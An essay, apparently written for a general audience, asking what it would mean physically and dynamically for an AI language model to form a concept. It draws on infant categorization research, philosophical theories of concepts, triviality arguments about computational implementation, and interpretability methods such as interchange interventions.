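# What it would mean for an AI system to formulate a concept, in physical and dynamic terms

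## What does the question ask?

A concept is an inner representation that groups different instances together and that its owner can use to think about them. A child who has the concept of an animal can group a spaniel, a herring and a wasp together, and can expect a creature she has never seen to eat and grow. Concepts are also the parts of ideas, if an idea is a whole thought. Nobody can think that whales are mammals without concepts of whales and mammals. Psychologists study how people acquire concepts, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what concepts are.

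Both inquiries now extend to AI systems, particularly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs can write fluently about animals, but that doesn't show whether anything inside them counts as having a concept, let alone forming one. A physical answer would identify the machine states that distinguish having a concept from lacking one, and what causes those states. A dynamic answer would describe forming a concept as a change that starts at one time and finishes at another.

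### Acquiring, using and originating

To formulate a concept can mean to acquire one, to use one in a particular thought, or to originate one. Acquiring a concept is a lasting change that enables a system to use it. Using a concept happens within a single stretch of processing, as when a child sees a starfish on a rock and wonders whether it is an animal. Originating a concept means acquiring one that nobody supplied by defining it, naming its instances or giving examples of its use. The way children come to think about animals shows that these three do not always happen together.

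Infants who cannot yet talk offer the best chance of observing a concept that nobody supplied. Psychologists show an infant a series of pictures from one category, then a new picture from that category and one from outside it. If the infant looks longer at the picture from outside, that is evidence that the infant has grouped the earlier pictures and included the new member. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* (Westermann and Mareschal, 2014) reviews this work, including a finding that three- and four-month-olds who had seen a series of cats looked longer at dogs, horses and people than at unfamiliar cats. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* describes something closer to the concept of an animal. After seeing pictures of mammals, two-month-olds formed a group that included new mammals and excluded furniture, although they had no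 word or rule for it.

Still, whoever chose a series of only cats had already done some of the sorting. Westermann and Mareschal report that the groups depend on which pictures are shown and even on their order. Psychologists also disagree about whether such a group, which may be based only on looks, is the beginning of a concept or part of a separate process.

Slightly older infants learn from other people how to divide things into groups. In an experiment that Westermann and Mareschal describe, ten-month-olds saw eight cartoon animals that shaded gradually into one another. Infants who watched in silence, or who heard one name for all eight, treated them as a single group. Those who heard one name for half the animals and another for the rest formed two groups matching the names, so they acquired a division they had not originated. It is less certain how much names help in general, as *Words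 and arbitrary actions in early object categorization* reports only weak evidence of an advantage for words.

Later in childhood, a child can have a concept without using it. The psychologist Susan Carey devised a task in which a child learns that one creature has something unfamiliar inside it and then judges what else has it. Four-year-olds who heard this about a person extended it to many animals, but those who heard it about a dog did not. For decades researchers took the result as evidence that young children cannot yet think of a person as one animal among others.

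Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Humans (really) are animals*, tested that reading on 62 five-year-olds from the Chicago area. Each child learned that either dogs or people have "andro" inside them. An experimenter then read to the child for three minutes, either from a story about bears who wear clothes and hold birthday parties or from a children's encyclopedia with photographs of bears foraging and building dens. Among children who had learned the fact about a dog, 69 per cent extended it to a new bear after the story and 94 per cent after the encyclopedia. Each group had only about fifteen children, so the percentages are rough. But children who had heard the encyclopedia no longer extended the fact more readily from people than from dogs.

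Waxman and colleagues conclude that five-year-olds can think about animals in both ways and that the book affected which way they used. The children probably already had the biological concept but weren't using it. Three minutes with a book about the habits of bears could conceivably have taught it to them from scratch, but that is hard to reconcile with the same group's earlier finding that three-year-olds showed no preference for people.

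Using a concept does not require believing anything, either. A child can wonder whether a sponge is an animal and never settle the matter. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a paper on David Hume's theory of causal judgment, makes this point about suppositions. Wu also distinguishes experience that gives a learner evidence for a claim she already understands from experience that gives her what she needs to understand the claim. A child who grows surer that sponges are animals has changed her mind a little but has not acquired a concept.

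### Abstract objects, abilities and inner representations

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, and the choice matters to anyone who wants a physical account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out the main options. Some philosophers take concepts to be abstract objects, namely the meanings of words, or "senses" in the tradition of the logician Gottlob Frege. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man, yet it can be news to someone that Orwell is Blair, so the two names must differ in sense. Christopher Peacocke, who defends this view, points out that there may be concepts which no human being will ever acquire, and no brain contains a representation of those. (His opponents reply that a type of representation can exist without any instances.)

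An abstract object has no location or date, and nothing causes it, so no event in a machine could create one. The machine could at most come to "grasp" a concept that already existed, and "grasp" is a metaphor that itself needs explaining.

Michael Dummett and others hold that a concept is an ability. On their view, having the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Machines can have abilities, and can acquire them at particular times. But an ability is a fact about what a system would do in various circumstances, and two systems can share one while differing completely inside. If we know only that a machine has become able to sort cats, we know that something in it has changed, but not what. Critics of the view argue that underlying representations and the processes that act on them best explain such abilities.

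A physical account therefore has to start by treating concepts as inner representations, which is also the default view in cognitive science. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, describes them as physical things that carry meaning, like printed words or data packets in a cable. One thought follows another because one set of representations causes the next. Shea also distinguishes a type of representation from its tokens. Someone who thinks about birds on Monday and again on Friday produces two tokens, or separate physical occurrences, of the same type. In those terms, using a concept means producing a token of it, and acquiring a concept means becoming able to produce such tokens.

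Starting with an inner state does not refute the rival views, since an ability theorist can treat that state as the physical basis of the ability. The risk is that there may be no such state. Daniel Dennett observed that it may make sense to say a chess computer thinks it should bring its queen out early, even though the computer has no representation with that content. A system can behave as if it had a concept when no inner state corresponds to it, so we have to examine its internals as well as its behaviour to find out whether such a state exists.

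### What is physically there in a language model

A language model on a computer consists of numbers stored as physical states, many of them electric charges. Most of these numbers are weights, which determine how the network responds to any input. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that they fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. In ordinary main memory, each bit has its own cell of one transistor and one capacitor, and the charge on the capacitor represents a 0 or a 1. Stored this way, the model's weights occupy more than a trillion capacitors.

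The capacitors leak, so the memory system has to read and rewrite the cells continually, every 32 milliseconds in one current standard (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Memory Specialization*). Even a weight that "stays fixed" is a pattern that the hardware keeps restoring.

Text enters the machine as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (not the tokens that philosophers contrast with types). In the simplified account given in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024), software splits "the cat sat on the mat" into six tokens and replaces each with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In its simplest form, a layer turns a list *x* into a new list *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are weights and *f* is a fixed rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The temporary numbers it outputs are called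 activations.

Layers in language models also contain an operation called attention, which compares each token with others in the text and mixes in information from them. As a result, the vector for "play" in "the children play" differs from the vector for "play" in "theatrical play".

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete. According to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a model with 70 billion weights must read all 140 gigabytes of them for each new token, while the activations and other temporary data typically take up less than 1.4 gigabytes.

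The machine discards most activations once the next calculation has used them, but it keeps some of the numbers that attention computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put the size of this store at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for about 128,000. A long run therefore builds up a large physical record of what the model has processed.

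A network's general design determines very little of what it does. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) cites theorems showing that even a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, though it may need an impractical number of neurons. The rest depends on the network's weights, which nobody writes by hand.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The model receives a passage of text and gives some probability *p* to the token that came next. The loss, *L* = −log *p*, measures how poor the prediction was. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. A second calculation then runs backwards through the layers and determines, for each weight *w*, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*. The training program changes the weight to *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,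 where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the gradient is 0.3 and *η* is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.003. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the same cycle and adds that a single step often pools the gradients from several batches of text. Training repeats the step over enormous quantities of text. Nothing in the formula refers to animals or to any other category, so if a grouping of animals appears in the network, it results from many small steps, each calculated to lower the loss.

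### Two timescales

A language model changes on two timescales. Its weights change during training, over days or months. During a run, in which the trained network processes one input and produces one output, normally only the activations and the text change. Li and colleagues call the weights "typically immutable" at this stage.

A model uses concepts, if it has any, during a run. Acquiring one may not require training. A run doesn't change the model's weights, but a user can define a new word in the middle of a conversation, and the model may then apply the word for as long as the definition stays in the text. If the software saves that text and supplies it again the next day, the change has outlasted the run. Whether the model has acquired a concept then depends on how long a change must last and on whether the saved text counts as part of the system.

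Training raises a similar difficulty. Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a model inside a training procedure is not interchangeable with the same model after the procedure ends, and that any claim about a capacity to learn has to specify which one it concerns. If a concept of an animal arose during training, the system that formed it may have been the network together with the training program and the data. The chatbot that people later talk to would have inherited the concept, but that would not show that it could form another.

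### The calculator

Few people would say that a pocket calculator has formulated the idea that seven and five make twelve, even though its output corresponds to that idea. When someone presses 7, +, 5 and =, the keys set voltages, the voltages switch transistors, and the display shows 12. The calculator has inner states that stand for numbers, at least for the person holding it, and those states cause one another in the right order. (Philosophers dispute whether the device would be computing at all without somebody to interpret it.) It also gives correct answers to sums that nobody has ever entered before.

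At the hardware level, a language model works as a calculator does, using charges and transistors to do a great deal of multiplication and addition. Size alone does not seem to explain how a system could formulate a concept, since a warehouse full of calculators has no more ideas than one calculator. Lasting change is not enough, because a calculator's memory key stores a number until someone clears it. A new inner state is not enough either. Wu grants that a route planner generates a new representation, in one sense, whenever it computes a new path, although the planner may have no way of making a map.

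Someone could reply that the calculator does have a very thin concept of number, and that people deny this only out of prejudice. Answering this requires saying what the calculator lacks. Its makers fixed its circuits at the factory, so no encounter with quantities shaped how it handles a 7. Its state for 7 leads only to more arithmetic, whereas a child who has the concept can apply it to eggs or days of the week. Training did shape the language model, and its state for "seven" may well connect with eggs, or at least with the word "eggs". Are these differences enough to turn running a computation into formulating an idea, or is something else needed?

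## When does a physical process count as a computation?

People describe both calculators and language models as computing. But a calculator is a physical object, while adding seven and five is an abstract procedure. Philosophers say that a physical process implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. Claims about concepts in machines depend on this relation, called implementation. An engineer can measure the charge on a capacitor, but before she can say that the charge is part of a representation of animals, she needs a way to work out which computation the physical states carry out.

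### Matching physical states to abstract ones

*Computation in Context* (2024) sets out the standard definition, called the simple mapping account. This account uses a function *f* that maps the physical states of a system to the states of an abstract machine. The system implements the machine if its state changes mirror the machine's. Suppose the system is in a physical state *p*₁, where *f*(*p*₁) = *m*₁, and the machine's rules lead from *m*₁ to *m*₂. To implement the machine, the system must then go into some state *p*₂ for which *f*(*p*₂) = *m*₂.

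For a calculator, *f* might assign 1 to every voltage above a threshold and 0 to every voltage below it. As the calculator adds, *f* maps the changing voltages to the steps of a binary addition. No two presses of a key produce exactly the same voltages, so *f* has to group many physical states under one abstract state. Grouping also explains how an electronic calculator and a brass one with cogs can carry out the same addition. But the definition puts no limit on this grouping, which creates a problem.

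### A clock that runs any program

*Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir 2012) summarises an argument by Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. Suppose we call a clock's states at one, two, three and four o'clock *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄, and an abstract machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we label *s*₁ and *s*₃ as A, and *s*₂ and *s*₄ as B, then by this argument the clock implements the machine between one and four o'clock. Under a different grouping, the same clock over the same three hours implements a machine that moves from A to B and stays there.

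| Time | State of the clock | Alternating machine | Machine that stops at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | *s*₁ | A | A |
| 2:00 | *s*₂ | B | B |
| 3:00 | *s*₃ | A | B |
| 4:00 | *s*₄ | B | B |

A longer program needs more states, and a clock that shows seconds has plenty. Putnam argued that an ordinary object exposed to its surroundings never returns to exactly the same state, so even a rock's successive states can replace the positions of the clock's hands. Searle remarked that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

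If the argument works, a language model does compute, but we learn nothing about the model by saying so. It would also follow that if running some program were enough to have the concept of an animal, rocks would have the concept too, which is absurd.

Searle concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer who assigns it. Lerchner, whose position *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) summarises, similarly holds that computation depends on a mapmaker. Others accept that everything computes. *Computing Nature* (Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli, 2012) describes a view on which the whole universe computes its own next state from its current one. This claim is much weaker than Putnam's, because it implies only that a rock computes what the rock does next, not that it also runs WordStar. *Computing Nature* adds that computation differs between levels of organisation, and reports Hector Zenil's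 proposal to measure how programmable a system is, meaning how it reacts to outside stimuli. A calculator would score much higher than a rock on such a measure.

### Sums that nobody entered

Most philosophers who want to keep the notion of computation have tried to tighten its definition. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that Putnam's argument fails but shows that we need a proper account of implementation. He objected that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. Someone who presses 7 + 5 on a calculator gets 12, and would have got 13 if she had pressed 7 + 6. We can match a rock's states to the steps of the first sum after the fact, but nothing we could have done to the rock would have made it go through the steps of the second under the same mapping. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to hold also for inputs and states that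 did not occur, which excludes the rock.

The clock is a more awkward case because it keeps alternating between odd and even hours wherever someone sets the hands, so it satisfies Chalmers's demand for the alternating machine. This is harmless, since the machine is so simple that a clock may as well count as running it. But Chalmers noticed a worse problem with a slightly richer system. If an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put, a suitable grouping of its states matches it to every machine that takes no inputs, including everything the machine would have done from other starting states.

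His remedy was to require the abstract machine's state to have several components, instead of being undivided like A. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, so one position on a dial can't stand in for two of them. In a calculator, for example, one group of transistors might hold a digit while another holds the number to carry. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the resulting requirement that the causal relations among the parts have the same structure as the machine's rules.

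These stricter demands have not ended the dispute. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, reports Putnam's reply that a mapping can also capture all the "would have" facts if we can define states however we like, including as "either this or that". Shagrir accepts that several theories of implementation avoid Putnam's conclusion, but argues that they still allow a weaker one, that a single physical system could implement several different complex machines at once.

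Bishop raises a different objection in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Circuits that a run never uses make no difference to what happens during that run, so he doubts that they could affect whether the system is conscious. This objection has some force for pain, since it would be strange if pain depended on unused circuits, but it has less force for concepts. A child who has the concept of an animal is ready to apply it to creatures she has not met, which is a fact about what she would do if she met them.

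### Which mappings are too contrived?

*Computational implementation* (Ritchie and Piccinini, 2018) starts from the ordinary judgement that digital computers compute and rocks do not. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain internal states according to a rule. The rule must be independent of the medium, which means it concerns only differences such as high and low and could apply equally to voltages or cogs. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function, and a stomach doesn't because its function depends on the chemistry of food. The clock's function is to show the time, which doesn't depend on our labels A and B.

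This account fits the calculator well, since the calculator's makers built it to add. It is harder to apply to a language model's internal states, because the designers wanted good predictions of the next token and did not assign any state the job of representing animals. A defender could say that training gave the states their functions by strengthening whatever lowered the loss. That reply needs a separate argument, because it extends the account from what people intended to what a training process selected.

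Other proposals restrict the mapping directly. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* proposes a limit on which physical states may count as the same computational state. Some philosophers would allow only "natural" groupings of physical states, which would exclude grouping two patterns of molecules that have nothing else in common. But a neural network's groupings may look unnatural too, because training by gradient descent tends to spread a piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. A rule strict enough to exclude Putnam's groupings might therefore exclude the states that matter in a network.

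Another proposal is to count only mappings between states that represent something, which Jerry Fodor summarized as "no computation without representation". This requirement may help with calculators, whose users agree on what the digits mean. But it risks being circular here, because we want to use a machine's computations to find out whether it contains representations at all.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak has compared the triviality arguments of Putnam, Searle and others. He concludes that they defeat the simple mapping account, and that more sophisticated accounts can avoid them only by accepting other drawbacks. This seems true of the repairs above. Chalmers has to say what counts as a separate part, Piccinini needs a theory of functions, and a naturalness rule may exclude too much.

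### Swapping inner states

The argument has to stay theoretical for a rock, since nobody can set its molecules to chosen values. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) points out that an arbitrary mapping like Putnam's normally gives us nothing to intervene on, because the rock isn't physically organised to update the variables that the mapping assigns to it. In a neural network, however, researchers can record every activation and overwrite any of them during a run. They can therefore test whether the network implements an algorithm by changing its internal states and checking whether its later states and outputs change as they would in the algorithm.

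Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, the answer is "yes" for two squares followed by two smiling faces, since both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a square and a circle followed by a smiling face and a frowning one, since neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate steps, one to work out whether the first pair matches and one to do the same for the second, and then compares the results.

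A network could get the right answers in some other way. To find out whether it uses this algorithm, researchers perform an interchange intervention, which goes as follows:

1. They run the network on one input, called the base. Take two squares and two smiling faces, for which the answer is "yes".
2. They run it on a second input, the source, such as a square and a circle followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. The answer is "yes" again. They save the activations that they suspect of recording whether the second pair matches.
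3. They run the base input again, but partway through they overwrite those activations with the saved ones and let the network finish.
4. They compare the network's answer with what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

In this case the algorithm would have "match" for the first pair, from the base, and "mismatch" for the second, from the source, so it would answer "no". Neither input produces a "no" by itself, so if the network answers "no" after the swap, the researchers have evidence that they found the right activations. They repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network agrees with the algorithm.

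The state researchers are looking for may span more than one neuron. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand, one neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Inputs of 5 and 3 give outputs of 2 and 0. Both outputs are 0 exactly when the inputs are equal, so the two neurons together represent a match.

Researchers may therefore redescribe the activations before swapping. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and the rest of the network depends only on their sum. The base input gives them the values 3 and 1, and the source gives 1 and 5. Swapping either neuron alone would change the sum by the wrong amount. Instead, the researchers rewrite each pair as a sum and a difference, which gives (4, 2) for the base and (6, −4) for the source. They put the source's sum into the base, which makes (6, 2), and convert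 back to activations of 4 and 2. An alignment map is the function that redescribes the activations. It has to be reversible so that the researchers can convert each redescription back to exactly one set of activations.

Geiger and colleagues turn this into a definition of implementation, which they call causal abstraction. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. The function *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and *ω* translates interventions in the same way. The network implements the algorithm when

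*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same result as when we translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm. This must hold for every intervention that the translation covers, so a match on one run is not enough. In an earlier experiment that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network on the matching task and found the algorithm in it. They had to rotate the space of activations first, because groups of individual neurons did not line up with the algorithm's steps.

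### Sutter and colleagues' theorem

Causal abstraction looks like the answer to Putnam, since it demands that the mapping hold for other inputs and for direct changes to inner states. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it becomes trivial too if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. Under five assumptions, every neural network implements every algorithm for the task it performs. (The interventions in question set inner states to values that some input, possibly with earlier swaps, would produce.)

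The first assumption is that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can. The second is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. The third is that, at every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer. The fourth is that the network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer. The fifth is that the network performs the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues defend these assumptions as reasonable for modern networks, but concede that the second and third can fail in some settings.

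The proof works because any intermediate step can be calculated from a layer that still contains all the information about the input. Suppose the algorithm checks whether the second pair matches. A complicated enough map can calculate this from the activations, even if the network never does, and store the result in a separate coordinate. When the researchers swap that coordinate and convert back, the map can produce activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

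Sutter and colleagues do not discuss Putnam, but Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than his. The theorem's mapping still holds when the input or the network's inner states are changed, whereas Putnam's matched only a single history. Geiger and colleagues think the theorem plausibly defeats every causal account of implementation that philosophers had proposed.

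Sutter and colleagues tested whether the maps that had been proved to exist could be found in practice. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and trained them by gradient descent on swaps whose correct results they knew. On the matching task, linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, became much less accurate at the third layer of a trained network. The more powerful maps were close to perfect at every layer, and they also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy in a network whose weights were still random.

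The language experiment used the Pythia models, a family of small language models that researchers can examine at successive stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate step is to determine whether the person acting in the second sentence is the first or the second of the two people named. It then picks the other one. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only those with 160 million or more ever learned the task.

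The interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 per cent in untrained models with random weights, at every size. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The fully trained versions of the two smallest models could not do the task either, but the maps still matched them to the algorithm, though less accurately.

A random network probably hadn't worked out who gave the mango to whom. The map is more likely to have done so, since it was trained on the right answers. Another result supports this. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. But it had done more than memorise its examples, since it worked on new sentences with familiar names.

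The 410-million-weight model began to get the task right at around step 3,000 of its training. A map with eight layers matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. One natural reading is that as the model learned the task, it came to compute the intermediate step itself, so the map had to compute less.

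### Are simple maps safe?

There is a physical reason to favour linear maps. Each layer starts by multiplying its input by weights, which is a linear operation, so if a linear map can read a piece of information out of the activations, the next layer probably can too. Sutter and colleagues find this intuition appealing but say that they cannot justify it formally. Allowing only linear maps would also exclude some of the ways that small networks store information. Geiger and colleagues mention some networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a form that no linear map captures.

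Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is", "the woman are"). They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to look for this rule in a Pythia model. Swapping the inner state from one sentence into another shifted the verb as the invented rule required.

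The map did this by linking two directions in the space of activations. One separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and moving the activations along the other made a plural verb more likely. Because the map linked them, swapping the gender pushed the model towards a different verb. The model does not link them this way in its ordinary operation.

The same paper also includes an example that could mislead even a careful researcher. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99 per cent of the time. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one from the units to the tens, and perhaps the model does too. If so, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with the slightly flexible map. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got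 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this does not prove that the model never uses those dimensions. But it is strong evidence that the map provides a way to control the answer but does not describe how the model adds.

### What a claim about concepts has to specify

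These results are compatible with computation being real. A calculator, for example, implements addition under a short, simple mapping that engineers can write down before anyone presses a key, and the mapping keeps working for new sums. But the results do mean that anyone who claims a network "contains" some algorithm or intermediate state has to name the mapping and give a reason for choosing it.

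Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, accept that a network implements an algorithm relative to any map, because even a bizarre map gives some control over the network. But they don't think every such statement is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens in cases we have not tried. If a child compares pairs of faces by the algorithm above, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell up from down. A map that depends on peculiarities of the faces she has already seen gives us no reason to expect this. They cite work in which researchers used linear maps to locate an algorithm's steps in language models, which helped predict how the models would behave on variants of a task.

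In practice, it makes little difference whether we call the bizarre cases bad explanations or false claims. A researcher who reports that a network has a state for "animal" should be able to show that her map fails on a network with random weights, that it works for animals she did not use to build it, and that removing the state damages the network's handling of animals. If removing the state does no damage, that leaves some doubt about her claim, since networks can compensate for the loss. But if the map also works on the random network, that suggests the grouping came from her map.

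There may be more than one acceptable way to map a physical process onto a computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop looking for the one true way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain, and all of these descriptions can be correct. This is very different from Putnam's conclusion that every description is as good as every other.

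The choice of map also affects whether and when a concept forms. Suppose, for illustration, that the intermediate step in the mango task counted as a concept. Under the eight-layer map, the Pythia model had that step before training, so training could not have produced it. Under a linear map, the step appeared gradually as the model learned the task. The weights and activations are the same in both descriptions. Anyone who says that a network formed a concept between two dates therefore has to use the same kind of map at both dates and explain why that kind of map reveals what the network itself can use.

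## What must an inner state do to count as a concept?

Even a well-tested map from physical states to abstract ones can't establish that any of the physical states is a concept. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room cools. When the temperature falls to 60 degrees Fahrenheit, the strip closes a switch and the furnace comes on. The mapping from the strip's curve to the temperature is short and simple, and it holds in rooms where nobody has tested it. Bending the strip with a finger also starts the furnace. Yet few people would say the thermostat has a concept of heat or cold.

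In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares the thermostat to a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees red things, and to a lump of iron that rusts in some surroundings and not in others. All three respond reliably to a general kind of circumstance. Brandom finds it uninformative to say that a person is aware of the cold and the thermostat isn't, because "aware" here just means that the person understands her response. Philosophers have tried in several ways to say what understanding adds.

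### Grouping

A concept has to apply to different things, or nothing a child learned about one spaniel would help her with the next. The thermostat meets this requirement because it responds in the same way to a January morning and to a window left open in April. But even the iron groups its surroundings into two kinds, so grouping alone is not enough to make an inner state a concept.

People also have inner states that group things without being concepts. Shea's 2024 encyclopedia entry gives the example of speech sounds. English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, but they can do so without a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. A four-year-old who never confuses "rock" with "lock" may never have thought about the sound /r/. The infants who looked longer at a dog after a series of cats may likewise have grouped the cats together without having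 a concept of a cat.

### Recombination

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that concepts must combine freely, a requirement he called the generality constraint. If someone can think that *a* is *F*, she must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* she can think about. A child who can think that the spaniel is hungry and that the herring is silver can therefore think that the herring is hungry.

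Evans's reason was that thinking the spaniel is hungry draws on two abilities, one for thinking about the spaniel and one for thinking about hunger. If the child could think about hunger only in connection with this spaniel, we would have no reason to say that her thought had a separate part about hunger. Recombination also lets a thousand concepts of things and a thousand concepts of properties yield a million simple thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers appeal to this productivity to argue that concepts are inner representations.

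The thermostat fails completely, since its strip cannot represent that the soup is cold or that the kitchen was cold yesterday. A rat's sense of direction is a better test. *Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022) describes place cells, neurons in and around the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Together they form a map, but it represents only spatial relations, so it could not represent that one spot costs more to rent than another. The human visual system has similar limits. It can attach a colour or a shape to an object it is tracking, but probably not a personality.

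In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn described a related property of thought, which they called systematicity. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and they don't learn the sentences one at a time. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that both thoughts contain the same mental symbols in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. They argued that neural networks work by strengthening associations, and that this doesn't guarantee that a network able to represent one of these thoughts can represent the other.

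One reply is that a network can combine lists of numbers and still record who did what. Paul Smolensky suggested using the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. Suppose a network represents a dog as (2, 1) and a man as (1, 3), and the roles of biter and bitten as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the dog by the biter role gives a grid whose columns are (2, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the man by the bitten role gives columns of (0, 0) and (1, 3). The sum of the two grids, with columns (2, 1) and (1, 3), represents "dog bites man". "Man bites dog" gives the same columns in the opposite order. The network can recover the biter by multiplying the grid by (1, 0), which returns the first column.

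More realistic role lists would have no zeros, so the dog and the man would both contribute to every number in the grid, but a suitable multiplication could still separate them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that such a network merely implements a system of symbols. That would not be a problem for a physical account of concepts, which needs parts that can recur in new combinations but doesn't need each part to have its own place in the hardware.

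It is harder to say how much recombination is enough. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the number seven is hungry, and some philosophers require only a reasonable range of combinations. By this weaker standard, an animal or a machine could have a concept that it combines with a few dozen others. It could also acquire a concept gradually, as more combinations became possible, and there might be no particular moment at which the concept formed.

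### Thinking about what isn't there

According to *Putting Thoughts to Work* (Camp, 2009), having concepts requires being able to recombine them and to use them independently of the stimulus. A child in bed shows this independence by wondering whether wasps sleep when there are none in the room. A creature that could represent food only when food was in front of it could react to the world but not plan. Camp's conditions don't mention language, so an animal without it might meet them.

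Some kinds of independence are trivial. A programmable thermostat can turn the heating on at six every morning, whatever the temperature, by following its clock without using its temperature sensor. Independence matters only if, when a thing is absent, the system uses the state that normally responds to it.

Place cells seem to pass the test of independence that the thermostat fails. As a rat explores, the cells for neighbouring spots become connected, so that activity in one tends to set off the other, and the pattern of connections comes to match the layout of the place. In Shea's somewhat simplified version, the brain plans a route by temporarily cutting the cells off from what the rat sees, smells and does. Activity runs along the connections, following one possible route after another, until the system has found the shortest. The cells then respond to the surroundings again and can guide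 the rat along that route. However, the rat's map doesn't recombine freely enough to satisfy Evans.

Quilty-Dunn denies that independence is essential. He follows Fodor in holding that concepts are representations of a certain sort, and that having one requires no particular mental ability. He argues that perception already represents objects by means of concepts, and that creatures have these representations before they can use them to reason. On this view, the ability to use a concept is evidence of having it, but the concept isn't the ability itself. A researcher who found the right kind of structure in a machine could then say that the machine had a concept, even if it hadn't yet done anything impressive.

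### A place in inference

The parrot that says "That's red" does not treat this as ruling out "That's green". It doesn't take "That's scarlet" as a reason to say "That's red", or conclude that the thing is coloured. According to Wilfrid Sellars, whom Brandom follows, this is why the parrot lacks the concept. A response has conceptual content only if it plays a role in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons. To grasp a concept is to know, in practice, what follows from applying it and what would be a reason to apply it.

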